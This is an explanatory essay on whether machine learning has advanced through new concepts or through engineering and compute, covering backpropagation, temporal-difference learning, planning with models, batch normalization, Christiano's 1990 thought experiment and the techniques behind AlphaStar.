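# Does machine learning advance through new concepts or by making known ones work?

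## Three ideas known by 1990

Machine learning is the study of programs that improve at a task through data or experience. The programmer supplies a learning procedure, and running it on examples determines how the program behaves. These programs now recognise images, translate text, play board games and write computer code.

Some researchers think machine learning's central ideas were in place by about 1990, and that progress since then has come from engineering, more data and faster computers. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), a popular statement of this view, traces nearly every recent advance to a breakthrough of the 1980s. Others think that conceptual advances, meaning new general ideas about how a machine can learn or decide, have kept arriving, and that later systems depended on them. The dispute also matters for forecasts. The 2018 essay *Brains and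 backprop* presents the choice as whether human-level AI is still "a deep conceptual problem" or already "an engineering problem". Much of the argument concerns three ideas: backpropagation, temporal-difference learning and planning with a model.

### Backpropagation

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, for example the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and the last layer holds the output. Every unit above the first layer multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the total. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) used the logistic function, y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any total x into a number between 0 and 1. Learning changes only the weights.

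Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, which researchers call the loss. Rumelhart and colleagues took the difference between each output and its target, squared it, added up the squares over all outputs and all training cases, and halved the sum. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight, it uses the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight (how fast the loss would rise if the weight rose slightly) and moves the weight the other way:

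w ← w − ε · ∂E/∂w

Here E is the loss and ε is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step.

In a network with no layers between input and output, these derivatives are easy to find, and researchers had learning rules for such networks by about 1960. Networks with hidden units, the units in the layers between, are harder to train. The training data contain targets only for the output units, so the learning procedure has to determine what the hidden units should represent. Backpropagation computes every derivative with one forward run and one backward sweep through the network, whereas changing each weight slightly and measuring the effect on the loss takes at least one run per weight.

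A chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output, with no curves, is enough to show the method. Let the input x be 1, the first weight w1 be 2, the second weight w2 be 3 and the target be 5. The forward run goes like this:

- hidden unit: h = w1 · x = 2
- output: y = w2 · h = 6
- loss: ½(6 − 5)² = 0.5

The backward sweep starts from the output, where the derivative of the loss is y − 5 = 1. Since the output is w2 times h, the derivative for w2 is 1 · h = 2, and the derivative for the hidden unit h is 1 · w2 = 3. Since h is w1 times x, the derivative for w1 is 3 · x = 3.

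With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves w1 from 2 to 1.7 and w2 from 3 to 2.8. The output becomes 4.76 and the loss falls to about 0.029. The size of the step matters a good deal. With the same gradients, a learning rate of 0.5 would lower the output to 1 and raise the loss to 8.

The saving comes from reusing derivatives. The hidden unit's derivative was calculated from the output's, and the derivatives in a layer further down would be calculated from the hidden unit's in the same way. This is the chain rule of calculus, applied backwards from the output. In a full network, a unit usually feeds several units above it, so its derivative is a sum with one term for each of those connections, and the slope of each curve enters as a factor.

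Rumelhart and colleagues tried the procedure on two small tasks. In one, the network received six binary inputs and had to classify the pattern as symmetrical about its middle or not. A single input gives no evidence about symmetry, so a network without hidden units cannot do this. A network with two hidden units found a solution after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. Its weights in mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so any symmetrical pattern summed to zero at both hidden units.

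The other task used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to name the person related to the first in that way. It was trained on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees and got the remaining four right. Each person had a separate input unit, and the input did not mark nationality or generation. Yet after training, one hidden unit mostly separated English people from Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family.

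The researchers conceded that gradient descent can stop in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights makes the loss worse although better weights exist elsewhere. They had encountered bad local minima only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few connections removed the problem. They also credited David Parker and Yann Le Cun with independently discovering variants of the procedure.

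### Temporal-difference learning

Backpropagation in this form needs a target for every case, and a game-playing program has none. It may lose after forty moves, and the result doesn't show which move was to blame. Reinforcement learning deals with such problems. An agent, here the program, starts in a state, such as a position on the board. It takes an action, and the environment returns a reward (a number) and a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards under its policy, after discounting later rewards. A reward that arrives s steps later is multiplied by γ^s, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

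Richard Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) analysed a way to learn values that starts correcting estimates before the final result is known. It illustrated the method with a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A conventional method waits until Saturday and then corrects every estimate made during the week. A temporal-difference (TD) method raises the estimate for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made. This spreads the computation over the week and takes less memory, because the method does not have to store every forecast until Saturday.

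For an agent that collects rewards as it goes, the simplest TD rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where V(s) is the estimated value of the state the agent was in, r the reward it received, V(s′) the estimated value of the state it reached, and α the learning rate. Take V(s) = 0.5, V(s′) = 0.8, r = 0, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The reward plus the discounted next estimate comes to 0.72, which is 0.22 above the old estimate. A tenth of that difference is 0.022, so V(s) becomes 0.522.

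The rule corrects one guess using another, which Sutton called bootstrapping. He admitted that this looks like a worse use of experience than waiting for the true outcome, but he answered with an example from game playing. A player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss nine times in ten. In a new game, the player reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from it into the bad one, and wins anyway. A method that learns from final outcomes rates the unfamiliar position as winning. A TD method rates it as poor because it led to the bad position, which is closer to the truth, since the win came from luck later on. Sutton also noted that TD gets the rating wrong if the bad position always leads to a win when reached from the unfamiliar one.

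He then ran an experiment on a random walk over seven states in a row. Each walk began in the middle and moved left or right with equal chance until it reached an end. The task was to predict, from each state, the chance of finishing on the right. Sutton made 100 training sets of ten walks each and presented each set repeatedly until the weights settled. The simplest TD rule gave the smallest error, and learning from final outcomes gave the largest. This was surprising because the outcome-based method provably fits the training data best, but a close fit to ten walks is a poor guide to how well a method predicts new ones. When Sutton presented each set only once, an intermediate rule that also passes part of every correction back to earlier states worked best.

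Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program already used this technique, adjusting its evaluation of each position towards its evaluation of the next. Sutton separated the technique from the larger systems that contained it and proved that, for linear predictions under certain conditions, the expected predictions converge to the right ones.

Sutton also explained how TD learning relates to backpropagation. Both deal with credit assignment, the problem of finding what to change after an error. Backpropagation finds which weights inside a network to change, while TD learning finds how each prediction in a sequence should change. The methods are easy to combine because the TD rule supplies an error from which backpropagation can calculate the weight changes. Charles Anderson had already combined them in 1986 and 1987, on a broomstick-balancing task and the Towers of Hanoi puzzle.

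State values do not tell an agent how to act unless it also knows where each action leads. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), gets round this by keeping an estimate Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over all actions b available in the next state. To act on what it has learned, the agent takes the action with the highest Q in its current state. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, classed the method as "model-free" because the agent never builds a model of its environment. They proved that the estimates converge to the true values of acting optimally if the agent keeps them in a table, continues to try every action in every state indefinitely, and reduces its learning rate suitably.

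A policy gradient method can do without values. It adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, in the direction that raises expected reward. The standard early example is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The network puts out a probability for each action, the agent draws an action at random from those probabilities, and every weight then changes by

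Δw = α · r · ∂ log π(a|s)/∂w

where π(a|s) is the probability that the network gave to the chosen action. A high reward makes that action more likely next time. The logarithm divides the change by the action's probability, which makes up for the fact that the agent tries rare actions less often. Williams showed that the average change lies along the gradient of expected reward. Backpropagation fits in here too, as the way to compute the derivative for each weight. Although the article dates from 1992, Williams had written up earlier work on the theory in a technical report of 1988.

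### Planning with a model

In reinforcement learning, a model is anything that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. The rules of chess are an exact model of what a move does to the board. A robot in an unfamiliar building would have to learn its model by moving around. Planning means using the model to work out the consequences of actions before taking them.

The simplest form is lookahead by one step. Suppose that one action brings no reward and leads to a state with value 0.8, and another brings a reward of 0.3 and leads to a state with value 0.2. With γ = 0.9, the first is worth 0.72 and the second 0.3 + 0.18 = 0.48, so the agent should take the first, even though its immediate reward is lower. If the state values are inaccurate, this choice can be wrong. Looking further ahead makes a program less dependent on them, but the number of sequences grows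 very fast. Fourteen moves with four options each make about 268 million sequences.

Dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman set out in the 1950s, avoids listing sequences. It uses the fact that under the best policy the value of a state equals the value of its best action:

V(s) = max over a of E[r + γV(s′)]

E is the average over the possible results of action a. Since values appear on both sides of the formula, one can find them by starting with arbitrary values, computing the right-hand side for every state, using the results as the new values, and repeating until the numbers stop changing. Each round calculates only one step ahead, but after enough rounds the values reflect consequences any number of steps away.

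This calculation needs the complete model in advance. In *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins recalls how that requirement led him to Q-learning. In 1987 he read a paper by Andrew Barto, Sutton and Anderson about a program that learned to balance a pole, and could not see what theory explained its success. He found the theory in a 1962 textbook on dynamic programming. Its methods required a known model, so he considered what an agent could learn if it did not know the problem's structure and met one state at a time. Q-learning was the simplest of the methods he arrived at.

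Q-learning does not use a model. *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) presents Dyna, in which the agent learns a model and plans with it. The agent takes a real step in the world, applies the TD rule to the result, and updates its model with what happened. It then takes a number of imaginary steps, in which the model supplies the next state and reward, and applies the same rule to those. Because learning and planning use the same update, the agent can stop planning at any time to act. Sutton acknowledged that other researchers had proposed or tested related schemes.

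In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton summarised results from a maze on a six-by-nine grid. The agent could move in four directions and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. It knew nothing of the layout at the start. Sutton compared agents that took 0, 10 and 100 imaginary steps for each real one. All of them got faster with practice, but those that planned with imaginary steps improved much sooner. With 100 imaginary steps, the agent was generally following the shortest path by its fourth trip.

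What the agents had learned halfway through the second trip explains the gap. The first trip had taught both kinds of agent only the last move before the goal, because no other move earned a reward. An agent without planning then learned about one more move per trip, working back from the goal. The planning agent also replayed moves from its model, which carried the goal's value back square by square, and by the end of the second trip its policy would reach almost back to the start.

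Sutton also changed the maze while the agents were running, with each agent taking 10 imaginary steps per real one. When he blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one, the version of Dyna that kept a separate policy and value function earned almost nothing more in the next 2,000 steps. The versions built on Q-learning found the new path after about 800 steps. In a second test, he opened a shortcut and left the old path clear. Only the version with a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time found the shortcut. Because this agent wasted some moves re-checking old options, it earned rewards slightly more slowly while the maze stayed the same.

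### What was still out of reach

The maze had at most 54 states, and each had its own entry in a table. Larger problems have too many states for this. A picture of 100 by 100 black or white pixels has 2^10,000 possible versions, so an agent with a camera would almost never see the same state twice. The natural remedy was to replace the table with a neural network that could generalise from similar states. Bradtke, writing in the early 1990s, cites attempts by Jordan and Jacobs in 1990 and Lin in 1992 to estimate Q-values with networks trained by backpropagation. But nobody had a guarantee that this would work. Sutton's 1988 convergence theorem covered only linear predictions, and Watkins had shown in his thesis that Q-learning may fail to converge when the estimates are not in a table.

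Exploration was another gap. The proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which is feasible in a small maze but not in a large world. Dyna's exploration bonus required a separate count for each action in each state, so it too relied on tables. Looking back, Watkins calls reinforcement learning "half an algorithm" and the control of exploration the other half.

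Dyna's planning had been tested only in easy conditions. The agent always knew exactly which square it occupied, and its model only had to store what followed each move. Sutton listed these restrictions himself and attributed them to the experiments rather than the architecture. His maze results could not show whether an agent could learn a usable model from camera images, or plan when it saw only part of its surroundings.

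Sutton and colleagues (1999) reported that REINFORCE, a policy gradient method, learned much more slowly than methods with value functions and had attracted little attention. It learns slowly because its updates are noisy. When a reward follows a long run of random choices, the update strengthens all of them, good and bad, and it takes a great many trials to average out the mistakes.

The networks were tiny. The one that learned the family trees had 36 input units, and the symmetry detector had six. Backpropagation applied in principle to networks of any size, but according to MIT Technology Review, Hinton and two of his students did not show until 2012 that deep networks trained with it could beat the best existing systems at recognising images.

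## What counts as a conceptual advance

People who disagree about whether a method was a conceptual advance are often applying different tests:

- Newness: had anyone stated the idea before?
- Difficulty: would other researchers soon have found it anyway?
- Consequence: what did it make possible?
- Generality: does it apply to more than one task, or explain more than one result?

A conceptual advance must be new and general. How hard it was to find and what it made possible aren't part of the definition, but they matter for forecasts. If researchers tend to find ideas soon after the field needs them, a shortage of ideas is unlikely to hold progress back for long. A new idea that doesn't make anything else possible gives no reason to expect faster progress. A method can meet some of these four criteria and not others, and backpropagation is a good example because its history is unusually well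 documented.

### Who invented backpropagation

Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued for years that the 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams gets credit for backpropagation that belongs to others. His *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014) begins with control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as rockets. Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961 used gradient descent on processes with many stages, applying the chain rule backwards from each stage to the one before. Stuart Dreyfus simplified the derivation in 1962. These methods did not explicitly handle links that skip a stage, or save computation when most possible links are missing.

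Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis covered any network of calculations, including sparse ones, and included computer code. The backward sweep took about as much computation as the forward run. But the thesis did not mention neural networks. According to the online essay *backstory of backpropagation*, Linnainmaa wanted to know how rounding errors build up in long computations. Paul Werbos made the connection to neural networks. Schmidhuber finds a preliminary discussion in Werbos's 1974 thesis and the first proper application in a 1981 paper.

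On this account, Rumelhart and colleagues mainly popularized the method. Schmidhuber's longer history, *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022), calls their paper an "experimental analysis of the known method". Schmidhuber accepts that the experiments demonstrated useful internal representations, but he complains that researchers who republished the method in the 1980s failed to cite earlier work, even in later surveys. His histories give his own laboratory a prominent place, but he does not claim to have invented backpropagation.

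Hinton conceded most of this. In a reply that Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) quotes, he wrote that he had never claimed the invention, that Rumelhart had made it independently long after people in other fields, and that the three authors had not known the history. He did claim to have shown clearly that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, which made it popular. Rumelhart had said something similar in a 1995 interview, where he counted at least three independent discoveries and said that nobody had really done anything with the earlier ones. This is harsh on Werbos, who had used the method in his thesis to fit a model of nationalism and political assimilation when the standard technique ran too slowly.

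The two sides agree about most of the dates but differ over which step deserves the credit. Linnainmaa had an efficient and general way to compute derivatives, but he was not writing about learning. Werbos saw that the same calculation would let a network with hidden units learn. If the advance was an idea about how a machine can learn, his claim looks stronger than Linnainmaa's or Rumelhart's. The 1986 paper contained an independent reinvention of the method and an empirical discovery about how it behaves, namely what the hidden units of the family-tree network had learned to represent.

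In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave a reason to expect such confusion. He argued that to discover something, people have to recognise both that it exists and what it is. This can take several people and several years, so there may be no good answer to who discovered oxygen and when. Linnainmaa had the procedure but not its most important use, and it is hard to judge when an idea is new if its parts appear separately.

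The repeated rediscovery of backpropagation suggests that the idea was not difficult. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science, and that many apparent exceptions occur because the others stop work after someone else publishes. Parker and Le Cun had both published their variants of backpropagation by 1985, so the field would almost certainly have had it without Rumelhart.

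But the rediscoveries in the 1980s don't show that backpropagation was easy to find earlier. Twenty years before, control theorists had the mathematics, yet neural network researchers could not find the method. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff trained a single unit by gradient descent, then spent years failing to train two layers. Widrow later said they would have given their "eye teeth" for something like backpropagation. Each of their units output one of two values, depending on whether the weighted sum of its inputs crossed a threshold. A tiny change to a weight almost always leaves such an output unchanged, so the derivative is zero and the chain rule gives no signal for adjusting the earlier layer. Smooth units, such as those using the logistic function, remove this problem.

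Part of the obstacle was the standard biological model of the neuron, in which it either fires or does not. Werbos recalled showing the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky recordings of neurons that fired in volleys of varying strength, which would have justified smooth units. Minsky replied that nobody would believe the two of them against the biologists. Werbos also recalled that his teachers at Harvard at first doubted that the method would work and wanted theorems. When he had simplified it as far as he could, they agreed that it would work but said that it was too trivial for a PhD. Werbos was recalling these events some twenty years later, and he had reason to feel wronged. Still, his account fits a general problem with the difficulty test, which is that a solution looks much easier once somebody has explained it.

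Judgements of backpropagation's consequence changed over time. When Rumelhart described the idea to Hinton in 1982, Hinton told him why it would not work, then spent more than a year on a different kind of network, the Boltzmann machine. In a 1991 interview, Minsky called backpropagation "not a good discovery" because it typically took 100,000 repetitions and could not learn anything difficult. In 2010, by Schmidhuber's account, his group set a record on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, by training deep networks with plain backpropagation on graphics processors. The method was the same, but the computers were much faster. How consequential a concept seems therefore depends partly on the hardware available at the time.

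Generality is the easiest test for backpropagation to pass. Researchers have used it to train neural networks and analyze rounding errors, and Werbos applied it to a natural gas model at the US Department of Energy. Most neural networks are now written in software packages based on it.

### How the description decides the answer

The age of backpropagation depends on how one words the idea. The dates here follow Schmidhuber's two histories.

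| Description of the idea | Date | Person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chain rule for derivatives | 1676 | Leibniz |
| Gradient descent through many stages, working backwards | 1960 | Kelley |
| Sending errors back through a neural network | 1962 | Rosenblatt |
| Training several layers of a network together by gradient descent | 1967 | Amari |
| Efficient derivatives for any network of calculations | 1970 | Linnainmaa |
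| The same calculation applied to neural networks | 1981 | Werbos |

Backpropagation can count as a new idea of the 1980s under the last wording, but under the 1967 wording it must count as a faster way to carry out an existing idea.

Whether any whole system counts as new also depends on how finely it is described. "Search plus learning" describes both Samuel's checkers program of 1959, which looked several moves ahead and learned from experience, and AlphaZero, the DeepMind program of 2017 that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Described that way, AlphaZero contained no new idea. But if the description includes the exact network, search rule and training schedule, every version of either program was new. The same difficulty arises in the essay *Five Months in Munich* with the transformer, the 2017 network design behind current language models. Schmidhuber had published a closely related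 mechanism in 1991, while the 2017 paper introduced the particular combination of parts that made it a general-purpose tool.

One way to choose a level of description is to use the coarsest one that still separates the methods that worked from those that failed. "Sending errors back through a neural network" is too coarse. Frank Rosenblatt, who built early neural networks called perceptrons, tried that in 1962, using rules of thumb to guess what the hidden units should have done. His method was unstable unless the first layer learned much more slowly than the second.

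"Following the gradient" is too broad as well, because it covers an unpublished learning machine of Minsky's that never learned efficiently. According to Werbos, the machine changed selected variables and measured the result, which gave one derivative per cycle. NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski trained in the 1980s to pronounce English text, had 18,629 weights. Minsky's method would have needed 18,629 cycles to find all of its derivatives once, while backpropagation finds them all in one cycle.

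At the other extreme, a description that fixes the number of layers or units is too specific, because backpropagation works with many numbers of each. A description at the right level is something like "compute each weight's effect on the error exactly, in one backward sweep through a network of smooth units". This is Linnainmaa's calculation, as Werbos applied it to neural networks.

The rule depends on fair comparisons, however. AlphaZero had vastly more computing power than Samuel's program, which could explain some of the difference in their playing strength. The difference therefore does not prove that "search plus learning" leaves out an important idea.

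### Batch normalization

Backpropagation had a clear explanation decades before it became useful, while researchers still disagree about why batch normalization works, even though it was useful immediately.

Networks usually train on small batches of examples. For each unit, batch normalization takes the unit's totals across the batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If the totals for four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the normalized values are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies these by one learned number and adds another, so it can use a different scale if that helps.

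In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) added normalization steps to one of the best image-recognition networks of the time, which then reached the same accuracy with 14 times fewer training steps. They attributed this to reducing what they called internal covariate shift. While a network trains, the weights in its earlier layers keep changing, so the distribution of inputs to each later layer keeps changing too. Normalization was supposed to hold that distribution steady.

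Three years later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They trained a standard image network with batch normalization, but added random noise after each normalization and changed the noise's mean and spread at every training step. This made the inputs to each layer less stable than in a network without normalization. Yet the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the one without. When they added the same amount of noise to the network without normalization, it learned nothing.

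A second experiment avoids a possible objection to the first, that each later normalization step removes part of the shift the noise creates. For each layer, the researchers computed the gradient, updated all the earlier layers, and computed the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how much the updates to earlier layers disturb the later one. Batch normalization often increased this difference, whereas the original account predicts a decrease. In a 25-layer network of purely linear units, the two gradients were nearly the same without normalization and almost uncorrelated with it, yet the normalized network trained far better.

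Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization helps by making the loss smoother. Gradient descent bases each step on the slope at the current weights, but the slope can change a lot over the step, which is why too high a learning rate can raise the loss. On a smoother loss, the gradient stays accurate over a longer distance, so larger steps are safe. By their measure, gradients early in training were almost a hundred times more predictable in the normalized network than in a plain one. They also tried dividing by other measures of size instead of the standard deviation. With these variants, the input distributions shifted more than in a plain network, but training went about as well as with batch normalization.

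The case against the first explanation is stronger than the case for the second. The experiments used small images and simple linear networks, and showing that the loss is smoother does not establish that smoothness causes all of the benefit. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) instead attributes the benefit to normalization separating the length of a weight vector from its direction, so that training can adjust each independently. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that the original motivation "seems not to be a valid explanation", but adds that it was no worse than thousands of other vague claims in the field. The method kept its standing despite these doubts, and Ioffe and Szegedy received the Test of Time Award of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), a set of notes on the award talk,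 reports that the speaker discussed the later research for and against the stated reasons.

### Concepts, discoveries and details

Batch normalization scores very high on consequence, because by 2018 most deep learning models used it by default. It was only partly new. Ioffe and Szegedy cited several earlier attempts to normalize the values passed between layers, and their contribution was to build the normalization into the network and compute it from each batch. Its difficulty is harder to judge. Other researchers soon produced alternatives, but they had seen the original, so the alternatives do not count as independent discoveries in Merton's sense.

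Whether batch normalization is a general idea depends on what one takes the idea to be. The method works in many kinds of network, but it does not determine what a machine learns from or how it chooses. It helps gradient descent do what it already did, so it is an implementation detail, a choice made in carrying out an idea. Researchers discovered empirically that normalizing allows much higher learning rates. They tried to explain this more generally by internal covariate shift, but the evidence has gone against that explanation. If the smoothness account holds up, the general idea would be to rewrite a learning problem so that its gradients stay reliable over longer steps. Batch normalization would then be one instance of a principle that researchers understood only after they had started using it.

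David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told MIT Technology Review in 2017 that deep learning had been like engineering before physics. In his analogy, somebody builds a bridge that falls down, adds pillars so that it stands, and then everyone wants pillars. Batch normalization fits the comparison well.

Kuhn distinguished normal science, which solves puzzles within a framework the field already accepts, from a paradigm change, which replaces that framework and people's sense of which problems are worth working on. Requiring a paradigm change would set the bar for a conceptual advance too high. Temporal-difference learning qualifies as a general idea about how to learn from predictions, though it did not overthrow an existing framework. Kuhn's distinction still helps separate consequence from generality, because a technique can spread to nearly every network without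 changing anyone's view of what learning involves.

An implementation detail can be essential to a method. One of Hinton's first objections to backpropagation in 1982 was that it could not break symmetry. If two hidden units start with identical weights, they compute the same output and receive the same correction, so they stay identical however long the network trains. A hidden layer of a hundred such units is no more useful than a single unit. The standard remedy is to start from small random weights, a detail without which the units in a hidden layer cannot learn to represent different things.

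## The case that the main ideas were known by 1990

A commenter on *Brains and backprop* gave an unusually precise version of this case in 2018. The commenter recalled asking Paul Christiano, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, how many nontrivial theoretical insights were still needed for superintelligent AI. The commenter remembered Christiano answering "plausibly zero or one" and adding that he thought there had been none since the 1980s. Before the conversation, the commenter had taken DeepMind's Go programs, AlphaGo (2016) and AlphaGo Zero (2017), as evidence that insights were arriving quickly. Afterward, the commenter attributed most of the recent progress to computing power and tricks, and expected superintelligence to take longer.

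The essay's author asked for examples of what would count as an insight, and Christiano replied with a thought experiment in which smart graduate students from 1990 get a big budget and all the non-AI technology of 2017, especially its hardware, software tools and data. He found it "pretty plausible" that 20 good students could come near the state of the art in supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers) and reinforcement learning within three years. He thought they would miss some clever ideas but find the most important ones. With only 60 person-years of work, they probably would not set records, but he expected them to get within a few years of the best systems.

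He then considered an easier version of the task, in which the students could ask for one bit of advice a month, such as whether to explore a particular approach. He thought they would more likely than not succeed. He called the advice a huge advantage, but did not think it could replace a nontrivial theoretical insight.

Christiano was less sure about generative models, which produce new data such as images. He guessed, without a strong view, that the students would invent generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes fake examples and another learns to detect them. He added that autoregressive models, which generate data one piece at a time, "aren't terrible anyway". Most large language models are autoregressive, which supports his remark.

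### The premises

Christiano did not set his argument out formally, but it needs three premises:

1. By 1990, researchers had the basic methods behind the systems of 2017.
2. Good researchers with the computers and data of 2017 would soon have found whatever else those systems needed.
3. An idea that people would find that soon is not a nontrivial theoretical insight.

There is good evidence that the basic methods existed by 1990. Backpropagation, TD learning, Q-learning and planning with a learned model had all appeared. Christiano also counted the basic ideas of convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across every part of an image, though he had not checked how developed they were by then.

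He was less willing to bet on students from the 1970s. They would have lacked these methods and spent more time on rival approaches, because neural networks trained with backpropagation became a prominent candidate for building general AI only in the late 1980s. But he did not think a single insight of the 1980s made the difference. He rated Q-learning as about as tricky as the 2017 AlphaGo Zero algorithm, and thought the students' chances would rise gradually with their starting date. If he is right about the difficulty, either both ideas were nontrivial insights or neither was, so 1990 does not separate a period of insights from a period of engineering.

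The evidence that the students would have found the rest quickly is weaker. Christiano reported that he had thought of the AlphaGo Zero and GAN algorithms independently while writing about AI safety, and took this as a sign that the ideas were natural and not very hard. He expected that there were many other such cases, and thought it reasonable for the credit to go to whoever got the idea working. But two ideas from one person are a small sample, and he had them when he could assume that large networks would learn well, which a student from 1990 could not.

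Getting an idea to work is often the slow part. *Brains and backprop* describes a field in which testing one idea can take a graphics processor weeks or years. The right algorithm may fail completely if settings such as the learning rate are slightly off, or if the computer is slightly too small. If a test took a month, a student could run only 36 in a row in three years, and a failure would not show whether the idea or a setting was wrong. A big budget would let the students run many tests side by side, but they would still need the results of one round before designing the next. Christiano acknowledged this problem. He worried more that there were too many small things to work out than that there were big insights to find.

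His description of the students' equipment is also open to some dispute. The software tools of 2017 included packages that carry out backpropagation automatically, and it is not obvious that these are "non-AI technology". The data would also give the students a strong hint about what to try. Researchers assembled ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, because they expected that a large and varied set of examples would help machines to recognise objects.

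### Hindsight, advice and quick rediscovery

One objection is that the ideas look easy only because we know which ones worked. In 1990 many sensible researchers doubted neural networks.

The best reply is that fast computers would give the students evidence, so they would not need hindsight. With the hardware of 2017, they could have matched the 2010 handwriting record of Schmidhuber's group within weeks, and the result would have given them reason to train bigger networks. This reply is strong for image recognition, where a simple method improves visibly as the network grows, but weaker for problems on which a nearly correct method scores no better than a useless one.

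The monthly advice raises a different problem, because it gives the students far more help than "one bit a month" suggests. Over three years, they would get 36 yes-or-no answers, which can distinguish 2^36, or about 69 billion, different plans. (Christiano did not make this calculation.) *Brains and backprop* also explains why advice about direction is valuable in this field: LeCun, Hinton and Bengio persisted with neural networks for decades before their colleagues stopped thinking they were crazy. A single reliable "yes" in 1990 could have saved other researchers years of work on other approaches.

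In practice the students could not use most of this capacity. Using it fully would require questions that each cut the remaining plans in half, and the students could not ask about an approach that none of them had imagined. Christiano also thought they could plausibly succeed without any advice. And learning that an existing method will work if one keeps going is an empirical discovery, not a conceptual advance. The objection therefore does not refute his claim about concepts, but it undermines the commenter's summary of recent progress as computing power and tricks, because researchers also had to learn which of the old ideas were worth pursuing.

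The third premise can also be challenged. An idea can be conceptual even if other people would soon have found it, as the history of backpropagation shows. GANs are another example. Christiano thought of them independently, which suggests that others would soon have found the idea, but it was not in the literature in 1990.

Christiano's best defence is that he was discussing forecasts. To predict when powerful AI will arrive, one needs to know how long missing ideas will delay it. If 20 students can supply those ideas in three years, the delay is short, whether or not the ideas count as new concepts. This is a good answer, but it replaces the claim that there have been no new concepts since the 1980s with the more defensible claim that new concepts take little work to find once the hardware exists.

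### The StarCraft prediction

Another commenter asked Christiano whether solving StarCraft by self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself, would need a major insight or only incremental improvement. In StarCraft II, each player runs an economy and can command hundreds of units in real time, while seeing only part of the opponent's activity. Christiano did not expect it to need any new insight. He thought it might need better techniques for scaling, different architectures to handle incomplete information and perhaps a different training strategy for the long games. Some "domain-specific junk" would probably help too, he said.

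DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the game's highest league, in 2019. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, report that it was rated above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. They describe it as a combination of "new and existing" techniques, and their references give dates for many of the parts:

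| Part of AlphaStar | What it does | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fictitious play | Trains against a mixture of all earlier versions | 1951 |
| TD(λ) | Passes part of each correction back to earlier states | 1988 |
| Long short-term memory | Keeps track of what the agent has seen so far | 1997 |
| Pointer network | Picks out which units to command | 2015 |
| Advantage actor-critic | Combines a policy gradient with value estimates | 2016 |
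| Self-attention | Relates each unit to the others | 2017 |
| V-trace | Corrects for learning from games that an older policy played | 2018 |
| Scatter connections | Combine information about units with the map | new |
| UPGO | Moves the policy towards games that went better than average | new |
| League training | Adds opponents that look for weaknesses | new |

League training has the best claim to be a new insight. Self-play can go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a program learns to beat rock with paper, then paper with scissors, then scissors with rock again. Fictitious play is an old remedy for this, but DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that it did not produce strong agents. DeepMind's solution was to train some agents to find flaws in others rather than to beat everyone. "Main agents" play the whole league, with more games against the opponents that tend to beat them.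 "Main exploiters" play only the current main agents and look for flaws in them, while "league exploiters" look for flaws that the whole league shares. DeepMind calls the need for exploiters the "key insight". The full league had 12 agents, each trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised processors.

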